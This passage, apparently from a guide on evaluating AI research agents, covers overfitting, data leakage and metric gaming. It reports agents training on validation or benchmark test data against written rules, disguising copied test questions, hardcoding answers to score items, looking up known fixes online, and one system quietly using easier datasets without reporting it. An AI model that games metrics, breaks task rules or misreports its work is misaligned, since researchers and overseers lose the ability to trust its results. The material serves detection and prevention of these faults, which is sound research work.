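Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs. About 60 per cent of the runs had no overtuning, 30 per cent lost at least a tenth of what they had gained, and 10 per cent ended up worse than they started. These shares leave out the 38.5 per cent of runs in which tuning barely improved the test score, because the fraction of the gain lost is unstable when the gain is close to zero. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half the runs and was severe in over 15 per cent.

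They then looked for causes of overtuning in 14,400 runs of random search on small datasets. Using 5,000 rows of data instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by almost half. Replacing a single validation split with repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over 25 different splits, cut the odds by 38 per cent. Flexible models were much more prone to overtuning than a simple linear one. The odds rose with the number of configurations tried, but the fitted curve levelled off at about 380 of the 500 configurations.

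Researchers who tune models on small tabular datasets therefore have good reason to check for overtuning. The same rates may not apply elsewhere. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test performance improved together over 200 tries, with only small gaps between them. None of this work involved agents, which can rewrite the training code and so have far more ways to fit the validation data.

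### Agents that see only a score

Researchers have reused the same public benchmarks for years, yet they appear to have overfitted them less than textbooks would predict. When others collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell, but the improvements measured on the old images largely carried over. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) suggests that this is because a successful recipe is usually a short list of familiar choices, such as an architecture, an optimiser and a learning rate, and a short list can hold little information about the quirks of one validation set.

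They tested this with agents running on Claude Opus. The eight tasks were predicting income from census records, classifying synthetic gene data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, two kinds of image classification, generating images, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and modelling text. The text task had 5 million validation tokens, and the others had 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples each. The agents never saw the validation data. They submitted a model and received a score, for up to several hundred rounds. Their instructions were neutral and told them to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose between them. The researchers checked whether the gains were real on a second set of the same size, which the agents knew nothing about.

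On all eight tasks, the score on the hidden set rose along with the validation score, and Bertran and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting.

To find out how much information a recipe needs, the researchers passed summaries between agents that had no memory of each other's work. Each time the first agent set a new best score, a second agent read its logs and wrote a summary of at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. A third agent then received the summary and the training data. It had no access to the validation data or the original code and was told not to do any tuning. In 38 of 41 cases its model matched the original, meaning the original's score was no more than 5 per cent better. The three failures were on image classification. On the text task, summaries worked down to 16 tokens and failed at 8, when they no longer included details such as the batch size.

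The 5 per cent margin is generous, so some of the 38 successes mean little. On the sentiment task, fresh agents given a blank summary averaged 91.1 per cent on the hidden set. The first agent in a companion experiment on the same task finished at 94.3 per cent, only 3.5 per cent better in relative terms, so a blank summary would have passed. The gene data were a harder test, because a blank summary led to 62 per cent and the final model reached 75 per cent.

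Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the model behind the agents could also have memorised parts of these public datasets before the experiment. The result on the gene data also eases this concern, because the researchers generated that dataset themselves and found no overfitting there either.

A short summary comes with a mathematical guarantee because the number of possible 32-token messages is limited, but the guarantee is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the guarantee is only that the third agent's validation accuracy is within about 20 percentage points of its true accuracy.

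### A guarantee from one-bit answers

A much tighter guarantee is possible if the harness limits what the agent learns. Blum and Hardt proposed a method called the Ladder in 2015 for competition leaderboards, which released a rounded score only when an entry beat the best so far. Bertran and colleagues reduce the answer to a single bit:

1. Before the campaign, the researcher fixes the largest number of queries, T, and of improvements, K.
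2. The agent submits a model, and the evaluator computes its validation score without revealing it.
3. If the score beats the best so far, the harness stores the model and answers "improved". Otherwise it answers "not improved".
4. The campaign ends after T queries or K improvements, whichever comes first.

The guarantee comes from counting the models the agent could produce. The validation data can influence the agent only through the pattern of answers it receives. If the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, each possible pattern leads to one model, so in principle someone could list all of these models before looking at the validation data.

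The first answer is always "improved", because there is nothing to beat. For the model that makes the *j*-th improvement, the other *j* − 1 improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1 queries, so the number of possible patterns is

Nⱼ = C(T − 1, j − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For any one model on the list, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its accuracy on *n* validation examples differs from its true accuracy by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). Multiplying by Nⱼ covers every model on the list. Setting the result equal to the acceptable risk of error, δⱼ, and solving for ε gives

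εⱼ = √( ln(2Nⱼ / δⱼ) / 2n )

With 5,000 examples, 50 queries, 7 improvements and a total risk of 5 per cent shared equally among the improvements, δⱼ is 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007. The first improvement has only one possible pattern, so ε is √(ln 280 / 10,000), or 2.4 percentage points. The margin then grows slowly:

| Improvement | Possible patterns | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
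| 1st | 1 | ± 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | ± 3.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | ± 3.9 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | ± 4.7 |

With 95 per cent probability, all seven scores are within their margins. Allowing 100 queries instead of 50 would raise the last margin only to 5.1 points. Reporting exact scores would widen the margin far more. Accuracy on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 different values, so the same counting argument gives a margin of about 21 points after 50 queries.

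A margin of 4.7 points is small enough to confirm a rise from 80 to 94 per cent but too large to confirm a gain of one point. Reducing it to one point would take about 110,000 validation examples. Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter version of the margin for models that are nearly always right. On one image task, this narrows the final margin to 2.5 points below the score and 2.0 above. On the five tasks to which this version applies, the validation and hidden scores differed by 0 to 1.9 points.

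On all eight tasks, agents that saw only one bit did as well on the hidden set as agents that saw exact scores, or slightly better. A plausible reason is that the agents were mostly choosing between approaches that differed greatly in performance. In a mature project where each gain is tiny, the lack of exact scores would probably hurt an agent more. The ladder also doesn't correct for seed noise, so a run with a lucky seed can still set the record.

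### Agents that can see the validation examples

Bertran and colleagues tried to cause overfitting to test whether their check could detect it. They put the validation examples and labels in the agents' workspace and told the agents that their only objective was to maximise the validation score. On five tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, and on two of those they added wrong labels, which reward memorising.

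On every task, the agents trained on the validation data. Some mixed it into the training set, and others fine-tuned the finished model on it. Choosing settings by their score on examples the model has trained on raises scores far more than repeated selection does. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) calls this practice a "more extreme and direct form of overtuning". At 38 of the 102 points where an agent set a new best, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the hidden score.

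Fresh agents then tried to reproduce each result from a 128-token summary. They failed in all 38 overfitted cases, because they had no validation data to train on. They also failed in 6 of the other 64.

Those numbers are impressive, but a failure to reproduce would be weaker evidence of overfitting in an ordinary campaign. Here 38 of the 44 results that failed to reproduce were overfitted, a high share because overfitting was so common. If only one result in twenty were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, about 36 per cent of failures would be real overfitting and the rest would be false alarms. The overfitting that the check caught was also crude. With a 5 per cent margin, the check can't detect a false gain of half a point, which is the kind that repeated selection tends to produce.

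### Picking the wrong submission

Results from MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions for testing agents, look much less reassuring. Agents produce many candidate submissions and must choose one without seeing the test scores. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier work, choosing by test score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some agents also did worse when they ran for longer, which researchers attributed to overfitting.

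Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested that explanation on 30 competitions. They first used the usual setup, in which each agent splits the data itself and reports its own score. The results stopped improving. The agents' submissions beat 56.8 per cent of human entries on average after 24 hours and 56.3 per cent after 72 hours.

The researchers then moved evaluation from the agents to the harness, which split the labelled data once, in the same way for every run. The agents trained on 80 per cent of the data. Scores on another 10 per cent, the search set, guided their search, but they never saw its labels. The harness used the last 10 per cent, the selection set, only to choose the final submission. With this arrangement, the average rose from 71.8 per cent after 24 hours to 76.0 per cent after 72 hours.

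When the final submission was chosen by its search score, test results kept improving as the hours passed. They should have become steadily worse if the agents had been overfitting the search set. Choosing by the selection set instead made only a marginal difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, such as lucky splits, and not from memorised data. They also saw bugs in the agents' scoring code that produced perfect validation scores.

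The comparison between the search and selection sets is good evidence that the agents didn't overfit a fixed, hidden set. It is weaker evidence about the earlier agents, which could see their own validation labels and may well have fitted them. The new arrangement fixed the splits, hid the labels and took scoring out of the agents' control together, so we can't tell from the improvement which change mattered most. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that real overfitting may appear when agents have more computing power.

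Brilliantov and colleagues measured the same problem in their study of harnesses. For each way of organising the search, they compared the submission the agent chose with the one that had the best test score. The figures are the average percentage of human entries beaten across 29 competitions, with 24 hours for each.

| Search method | Chosen submission | Best submission | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
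| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Always improve the latest version | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Always improve the best version | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Balance good versions against less-explored ones | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

Independent attempts produced a best submission as good as the long session's, but the harness was much worse at picking it out. The long session had the smallest gap even though it used the same validation code repeatedly, which suggests that reusing validation data wasn't the main problem. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that scores from independent attempts weren't comparable because each attempt had made its own validation split, so a submission could win because its split happened to be easy. They didn't test this hypothesis directly.

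They tried some remedies on independent attempts, with 12 hours for each competition. Starting every attempt from a shared baseline with one validation split cut the gap from 5.4 points to 2.0. But the attempts became less varied, the best submission got worse, and the chosen one beat 61.2 per cent of human entries instead of 62.6. The gap was 3.8 points with strict written guidelines on validation and 4.5 with a hidden validation set. The uncertainties overlap too much to rank these remedies. A researcher should judge them by the quality of the chosen submission, because a small gap can mean there was nothing better to choose.

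Part of any selection gap is also unavoidable. The submission with the best test score ranks first partly by luck, so no method that chooses without seeing the test scores could pick it every time.

### Why the results differ

Three differences between these studies probably account for most of the disagreement.

| Setting | Size of the validation set | Who made the split | Could the agent see the examples? | Result |
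|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML runs on small datasets | 100 to 1,000 with a single split | Researchers | No agent | Overtuning common, sometimes severe |
| Bertran, ordinary runs | 5,000 to 50,000 | Researchers | No | No visible overfitting |
| Bertran, stress test | 200 to 5,000 on most tasks | Researchers | Yes | 38 of 102 results overfitted |
| AIRA2, usual arrangement | Varied | Agent | Yes | No progress after 24 hours |
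| AIRA2, hidden sets | 10% of the labelled data | Harness | Not the labels | Steady progress |
| Brilliantov, independent attempts | Varied | Agent | Yes | Wrong choice cost 6.8 points |

**The size of the validation set.** If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 3 percentage points with 100 examples, 0.4 with 5,000 and 0.13 with 50,000. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* provides the most direct evidence because it ran the same search with two sizes of evaluation set. A language model proposed up to 1,600 changes to a classifier, and the harness promoted whichever looked best in each round. The evaluation set overstated the final gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and by 0.15 with 10,000. The true gain was about 7 points in both cases, so overfitting did limited harm even with the smaller set and a loose promotion rule.

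If each attempt makes its own split, the scores reflect differences between the splits as well as between the models. This isn't overfitting in the usual sense, and more validation data only partly helps. The harness can avoid the problem by making one split and using it for every attempt.

An agent that can read the validation labels can train on them. In the stress test, agents did this even on the three tasks where the validation set kept its full size. Those agents had been told to maximise the score at all costs, so the test doesn't show how often agents would do it without that instruction.

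A moderate gap between validation and test improvements remains when the harness makes the split and hides the test data, as in FML-bench. Zou and colleagues ran six agents on the benchmark's 18 research tasks, with 100 experiments in each run. They measured improvements as a fraction of each metric's full range. The agents improved test scores by 0.13 to 0.19 on average. Their validation and test improvements differed by 0.025 to 0.045, which is 13 to 30 per cent of the test improvement, depending on the agent. These differences are absolute, so they include cases in which the test score improved more than the validation score.

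### Testing each promotion

The ladder limits the error in a model's score, but it doesn't show that each new version is better than the last. The more careful rule from *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, REUSE, tests whether a new version is better. In each round the agent proposes up to K candidates, and the harness compares each one with the current version on a fixed evaluation set. It counts only the examples that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, then calculates the probability that a candidate no better than the current version would win at least as many of them. If that probability is below a threshold, the candidate qualifies. The agent learns nothing about the evaluation set except which candidate, if any, the harness promoted.

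The threshold has to allow for every sequence of decisions that could have led to the current round. In round *t*, after *p* promotions, each comparison gets this share of the total risk α:

δ = α / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

The first two terms spread the risk over rounds and promotions. C(t − 1, p) counts the rounds in which the earlier promotions could have happened. The last term covers which candidate won each time and which one is now being tested. In round 10, after two promotions, with eight candidates a round and a total risk of 5 per cent,

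δ = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 512) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹

Half of this can go to the test and half to estimating the size of the gain. If the two versions then disagree on 200 examples, the candidate must win about 143 of them, compared with 113 in an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level. If the agent uses separate development data to pick one candidate per round, the candidate must win about 135.

REUSE matched the gain of the loose rule despite these demands, probably because its threshold is quite lenient in the first rounds, when large gains are easiest to find. The Bonferroni-style rule divides the risk equally among all the comparisons, so it is much stricter at the start. REUSE made no false promotions in 60 runs, while the loose rule made 75 in the 30 runs with the smaller evaluation set. The evidence comes from one simple classification problem and a small language model.

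### A procedure

For most campaigns, three sets of data are enough. The harness should create them once, before the first run.

| Data | Who may see the examples | Who may see the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | The agent | The agent |
| Validation set | The evaluator only | The agent, as a number or a single bit |
| Test set | The evaluator only | The researcher, after the campaign |

A separate selection set made little difference in AIRA2, and Schneider and colleagues cite a study in which setting one aside made the models worse because less data was left for tuning. A separate set makes sense when data is plentiful and a campaign ends with many candidates with similar scores. With only a few hundred examples and fast training, repeated cross-validation is a better use of the data.

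The agent can see exact scores in most campaigns, since ordinary score feedback caused no visible overfitting with 5,000 or more hidden examples. One-bit answers are worthwhile when the validation set is small or when someone needs a guarantee. In those cases, the harness can let the agent set aside part of the training data as a development set and use it freely, so that it still has numerical scores to work with.

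The researcher should plan to use the test set once, to score the final program and the original baseline together. Scoring ten finalists instead of one does little harm if the researcher chose them beforehand. By the formula used for the ladder, the margin on 5,000 examples rises from 1.9 points to about 2.4. But if the researcher puts the agent back to work after a disappointing result, the test set has become a validation set, and the next claim needs new data. The acceptance rules for seed noise also apply here, so the researcher should train both programs on several seeds before using the test set.

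The gain over the baseline should carry over to the test set, even if the score itself does not. Suppose the baseline scores 90.0 per cent on validation data and 88.5 on test data, and the final program scores 93.0 and 91.3. The final program scores 1.7 points lower on test data, but the baseline also scores 1.5 points lower. The gain was 3.0 points on validation data and 2.8 on test data, so nearly all of it carried over. If the gain on test data were only 0.5 points, the researcher should suspect overfitting and try an earlier version from the log.

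The test set also has to be large enough to detect a difference between the two programs. If they disagree on 4 per cent of 5,000 examples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.3 percentage points, so the test can confirm a gain of one point but not a gain of 0.3.

A new agent can check for overfitting by reproducing the result, which takes one more agent session and a few training runs. An agent writes a summary of the final recipe in 64 to 128 tokens, and the new agent builds the model again with only the summary, the starting code and the training data. The harness then scores the result. It is better to measure how much of the gain over the baseline comes back than to use the 5 per cent margin. If the original gained 3 points and the copy gains 2.7, the recipe works without any knowledge of the validation set, and the gain doesn't depend on an accident in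 the original code. If the copy gains nothing, the summary may have left out something important, so the researcher should try a longer one. If that fails too, the researcher should read the original code for any use of the validation data.

The strongest check uses data collected after the campaign, which neither the agent nor the language model behind it can have seen. A speech team could record a few hundred new clips, and a company could wait for next week's logs. New data may differ from the old in other ways, such as a new microphone or a holiday week, so researchers also need to score the baseline on it.

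## Checking for data leakage

Data leakage occurs when training, model design or selection uses information from the evaluation data, or information that won't exist yet when people use the model. Hiding the validation labels stops an agent from training on them directly, but it doesn't prevent other kinds of leakage. Leakage can raise the validation and test scores together, so a small gap between them doesn't rule it out.

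| Route | Example | Effect of using an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing fitted on all the data | Scaling patients' ages by an average that includes the test patients | Little change, since people make the same slip |
| Duplicates or related records | One speaker's recordings in both the training and test sets | More likely if the agent collects or splits the data, because agents often don't look at it |
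| Future information | Predicting at admission who will die, using the length of the hospital stay | More likely, because such columns raise the score |
| Test examples in training | Fine-tuning a model on a benchmark's own questions | More likely with internet access, because public test sets are easy to download |
| Answers found online | Copying the winning solution to a competition | More likely, because agents search quickly and widely |
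| Answers in the language model's training data | Recalling which model works best on a famous dataset | More likely, because an AutoML algorithm has no such memory |

### Future information

In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents build models that predict which patients will die in hospital. The simulated records included columns that nobody could fill in at admission, such as length of stay, procedures and later complications. The objective was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

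When told only to maximise AUC, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each used at least one column recorded after admission in all 10 runs. When also told that the predictive model had to make its prediction at admission and use nothing recorded later, neither agent used such a column in any of its 10 runs. The first instructions didn't specify when the prediction would be made, so the task description was mostly at fault. A simple algorithm with no language model also chose these columns, because they improve the score.

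One line in the program file therefore prevents much of this problem, but it shouldn't be the only protection. In an earlier round with older models, DeepSeek's agent broke the explicit rule in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4o broke it in 4.

Leakage may be hard to detect from the score alone. On real records from 430,731 admissions, the leaking columns raised AUC by only 0.07, which could be mistaken for a real improvement. They raised AUPRC more, by 0.38, because that measure is more sensitive when deaths are rare.

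A more reliable check lists when each column becomes available and rejects any that comes too late. A column computed from several others becomes available only when the last of them does, and the harness rejects any column of unknown origin. This check caught the leak in all ten tests, even after Bao and colleagues renamed the columns to look harmless, while a list of forbidden names caught none of the renamed columns. The check still depends on accurate records of where each column came from.

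### The kinds of leakage that inflate scores most

The harm from leakage ranges from none to severe. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effect on 2,047 tabular binary classification datasets, typically with about 1,900 rows each. For each kind of leakage, Roth ran a correct procedure and a leaky one on the same data and compared their AUCs.

| Leak | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
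| Scaling, binning or compressing the features using all rows | 0.001 or less |
| Using the test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Copying test rows into the training data, at a rate of 10 per cent | 0.013 to 0.026 for flexible models |
| Replacing each category with its average label across all rows | 0.021 |
| Splitting at random when the data change over time | 0.023 |
| Picking the best of 10 model configurations by test score | 0.040 |

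Leakage from preprocessing hardly mattered here, although textbooks warn about it most. For example, adding the test patients to a thousand training patients barely changes the average age, so including the test rows has almost no effect. One exception is replacing categories with their average labels, because averages that include the test rows put the test answers into the features. Another is choosing features on all the data when there are many columns and few rows. This raised AUC by 0.018 on average when there was more than one column for every ten rows.

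The figure for random splits comes from only 14 datasets with real timestamps, and one of them, on credit card fraud, contributed more than a third of the total effect. In 92 datasets of currency prices, where past prices are weak predictors of future ones, random splitting didn't raise the score.

Picking the best random seed also inflates the result. For random forests, which combine many decision trees built partly at random, the rise in AUC grew with the number of seeds K:

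rise ≈ 0.0055 + 0.0046 × ln K

The best of 10 seeds was 0.016 above the average and the best of 100 was 0.026 above it, so each doubling of the number of seeds adds about 0.003. Logistic regression gives the same model whatever the seed, so its best seed was no better than the average. In a separate experiment, Roth found that the best of 10 seeds was 0.045 above the average, nearly three times as much, so the pattern is more reliable than either number.

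The advantage of a lucky seed fades as datasets grow:

| Rows in the dataset | Best of 10 seeds | Best of 10 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| 500 | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| 2,000 | 0.059 | 0.053 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.039 |

All the seeds have the same expected quality, so the differences between them are noise, which shrinks with more data. Configurations also differ in real quality. Roth compared the best configuration with one picked at random, and on large datasets most of the remaining gap is a real improvement.

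The sudden fall between 2,000 and 5,000 rows is probably exaggerated. Noise that shrinks with the square root of the number of rows would fall from 0.059 to about 0.037, not to 0.007. Roth used different datasets for the two largest sizes, which may account for much of the drop. It would be unwise to treat 5,000 rows as a threshold above which seed-picking is safe.

Roth inserted the leaks deliberately and did not test neural networks, which can memorise far more than most of the models tested. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports the effect of leakage on a language model trained to find security flaws in code. Adding 20 per cent of the test set to the training data raised the model's F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11.

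### A test with flipped labels

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run whole research projects and write papers about them. The researchers invented a task so that neither system could already know the answers. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape", determines whether the row is accepted.

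To test for leakage, they secretly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels at random. With 20 per cent flipped, even the true rule scores only about 80 per cent, because it disagrees with every flipped label. A clearly higher score means that the model has seen the flipped labels or that something is wrong with the evaluation. With 10,000 test examples, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points

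so a score of 82 per cent is five standard errors above the limit and almost certainly not luck.

A score below the limit is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked. Suppose that a share *f* of the test examples gets into the training data and the model memorises them. A model that would otherwise score *s* now scores

s + (1 − s) × f

A model that has learned the true rule, with *s* = 0.8, reaches 82 per cent when a tenth of the test set leaks. A model with *s* = 0.7 reaches the same score only when 40 per cent of the test set leaks. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 60 per cent, so the check could have caught only a very large leak in those runs.

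Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. But four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs scored between 97 and 100 per cent, far above the limit. The code showed that the system sometimes used only part of the supplied dataset or made up an easier one, and its papers didn't always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, one of which scored 71 per cent against a limit of 70. A score above the limit is a reason to read the code, but leakage may not be the cause.

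The second fault was choosing easy benchmarks. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy ones, but it took the first four on the list in 82 per cent of its selections. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty, but when the list included the best known score for each benchmark, 47 per cent of its choices came from the easiest level.

The researchers also checked whether the systems reported only the more favorable of two metrics, and found no evidence that they did. However, the order of the metrics in the prompt strongly affected Agent Laboratory, and The AI Scientist v2 often reported metrics that nobody had asked for.

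Both systems had the fourth fault, choosing results by their test scores. Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each project and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The AI Scientist v2 then picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results in 49 per cent of 200 trials, compared with none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 per cent. Roth found this leak to be among the largest. It came from the harness, which showed the test scores to the component that picks the candidate, and withholding those scores until the choice is final removes it.

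### Test examples in the training data

Newer agents with internet access have trained models on test data. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), each agent had ten hours and one GPU to train a small language model to do well on a public benchmark. The agents could search the web and choose their own training data, but written rules prohibited training on the benchmark's test questions or answers.

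Another AI agent then read the code from each run and looked for violations. In an extended round of testing, it raised 23 contamination flags against five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received none.

Most often, an agent downloaded the benchmark and trained on it directly. Some agents copied test questions into scripts that supposedly generated synthetic examples, and one of them renamed the functions in the copied problems. Others studied the questions that the model got wrong and wrote training examples to match. The leaks that were hardest to spot came from public training sets that already contained problems derived from the benchmark.

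Some of these cases look like deliberate rule-breaking, but others could be honest mistakes. Studying a model's errors and writing new examples is normal with a validation set, but it was leakage here because the same benchmark was used for the final score. One benchmark's publishers had also put its evaluation data in a file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often assumed the label was correct. The AI judge had instructions to treat unclear cases as violations, so some of the 23 flags may be false alarms.

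There is only thin evidence that more capable agents are better at finding ways round the rules. Rank and colleagues suggest this because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. The findings do show that a written rule isn't enough when agents can download the test set, which is another reason to cut off internet access or use a private test set.

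### Answers online and in the model's memory

An agent can also look up a solution without touching the test data. Terminal-Bench's maintainers report that finding solutions on the internet is the most common loophole agents exploit on their benchmark of command-line tasks, and they now score such attempts zero. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software bugs. The agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63 per cent of its successful attempts. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the code's later history, the agent's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

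Those figures also suggest that looking up an answer doesn't prove that the agent needed it. The retrieved fixes account for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points when the agent couldn't retrieve them.

A company that wants the best model for its own data has good reason to let an agent read competition-winning solutions, but reading them spoils a test of how well the agent does research. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) warns that several systems for solving machine-learning competitions draw on libraries of past solutions, and that their developers don't report whether they excluded solutions to the competitions used for testing.

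Cutting off an agent's internet access doesn't remove what its language model learned in training. There are statistical tests for this kind of memory, but *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found them hard to interpret on models from industry and concluded that good records of where data came from are more reliable evidence. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gave three models only the file names of test cases and asked which contained a security flaw. All three scored between 49 and 52 per cent, so they hadn't memorised labels by file name, though they could have remembered the code inside the files.

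### An audit in five steps

An auditor needs the code and logs as well as the final report. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for leakage in 200 projects, half of which contained it. Given only the paper, the model was right 45.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. With the logs and code it was right 80 per cent of the time, but it also flagged 22 per cent of the clean projects. If leaks are rare, most flagged projects will be clean, as with the reproduction check for overfitting, so a person has to check each one. Outsiders often lack the material for such an audit. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that code had been released for 83 per cent of 24 research systems, but seeds or execution traces for only 38 per cent.

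The steps below start with the one that takes the least effort. Checking when each column becomes available is worth doing first, because most of the steps don't detect leakage of future information.

A log of every file read during training can help reveal data leakage. It should also cover downloads and any folders left by other runs. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) recorded file reads and had no false alarms in 960 control runs. Its logger worked inside the training program and could miss reads by other programs that the training program started, so tracing at the operating-system level is safer. A trace can't detect test questions that the agent has pasted into a script or saved earlier under another name, because the training program then reads only permitted files.

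**Researchers can check for leakage by searching for overlap between the training and test data.** Exact copies are easy to find by comparing files or rows. For near-copies, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two language models from Nvidia, describes using a search to shortlist similar pairs and a language model to judge each one. In two trials with planted contamination, the judge recognised 87.5 and 79.1 per cent of the contaminated examples, so a clean result doesn't rule out overlap. Searching for suspicious words creates more reading than it saves. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reports 348 hits from such a scan, none of which was a real leak. A text search can't show that two different recordings come from the same speaker unless the data include speaker names.

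The auditor rebuilds the split from the raw data, keeping all records from one person, device or source on the same side or putting later records in the test set, and only then fits the preprocessing, using the training set alone. The final program and the baseline both need retraining on the new split. Suppose the speech model from the sample program file has lowered the error from 6.8 to 5.2 per cent, but on a new split by speaker the baseline's error is 7.6 per cent and the final model's is 7.4. The gain has shrunk from 1.6 points to 0.2, so most of it came from recognising familiar voices. Rebuilding the split can't expose leakage through a relationship that nobody thought to group by, or through a column that contains future information on both sides of the split.

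**Rerunning the whole campaign, or its last part, with scrambled labels can reveal leaks.** One version of this test, used by Luo and colleagues, flips some of the test labels to show whether the model has learned from the supplied test file. It can't detect true answers from the internet or the model's memory, because those disagree with the flipped labels and don't push the score above the limit set by the flips.

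The other version scrambles the training and validation labels and leaves the test set clean. A model without leakage should then do no better than guessing, so a high score means that the answers came from somewhere other than the scrambled labels. *Talking Trees* (2025) used a similar test on agents that build decision trees, and warns that an agent may notice the strange data and decide not to use what it remembers. Scrambling also hides any leak that works through the training labels, including leaks of future information, because the model can no longer learn which columns predict the answer.

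Testing on newly collected data is the strongest check for overfitting. If the data date from after the language model's training cutoff, the test also rules out answers that were downloaded or memorised. *Sifting the Noise* tested its agent on software flaws from 10 to 12 months after the cutoff, and the agent still reached an F1 score of 95.5 per cent.

New data can still contain future information if someone extracts it after the outcome is known. If a hospital exports next month's records after the patients have gone home, the records will again include length of stay, and the model will look excellent. To avoid this, the hospital has to save each record as it stands at admission, run the model on that copy, and wait for the outcome.

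## Checking whether the score and the report mean what they say

Metric gaming is raising a score without producing the improvement it was meant to measure. An agent's report can also describe methods or results that the code and logs don't support. Neither problem shows in the score, so researchers have to check the files for both.

### A program that memorised its answers

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* documents a case of metric gaming in unusual detail, because its authors published every version of the code. The task came from a bot that helps people memorise the Quran. A user recites, speech-recognition software produces a rough transcript, and a program identifies the verses and divides the transcript between them. The program should reject any recording that isn't a recitation, but only four of the 258 recordings weren't recitations.

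The agents had to lower this score:

score = detection error + split error + rejection error

Detection error covers wrong or missing verses, split error is the share of words assigned to the wrong verse, and rejection error is the share of non-recitations that the program accepts. A perfect program scores 0. The starting program, which rejected everything, scored 2.

Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, worked under the same instructions. Each had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour.

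| First study | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Experiments per run | 12 to 13 | 16 to 30 |
| Lines of code | 202 to 341 | 387 to 486 |
| Verse identifiers written into the program | 0 in every run | 19, 39 and 41 |

Codex's score was about ten times better than Claude's, but all six runs arrived at the same method. The programs standardised the spelling, used short runs of words to find the right chapter, and looked for the best overall match between the transcript and the text. After 13 experiments, when every Claude run had stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044 against 0.062 to 0.088. It gained the rest of its lead in later experiments, largely by writing answers to individual recordings into the program. For example, one program contained a garbled transcript and the verse it belonged to.

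The setup made this easy because the agents were scored on the same recordings they worked with, and the error report printed the correct verse identifiers whenever a program made a mistake. The program file did not prohibit copying them.

Each verse identifier has six digits, so a short script can count them in the final code. The count is only a rough measure of memorising, because it includes identifiers with a legitimate use, such as marking where a chapter begins, and misses special cases that contain no identifier. One Codex program, for example, fitted a single recording with a rule that applied only when certain words were absent.

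### The second study

The researchers then hid 107 of the recordings and let the agents work on the other 151. They also removed the correct answers from the error reports, told both agents that a hidden set existed, and ran each agent in a fresh folder with no trace of other runs. Neither agent's final programs contained any memorised identifiers.

| Run | Score on visible recordings | Score on hidden recordings | Hidden score without rejection error |
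|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
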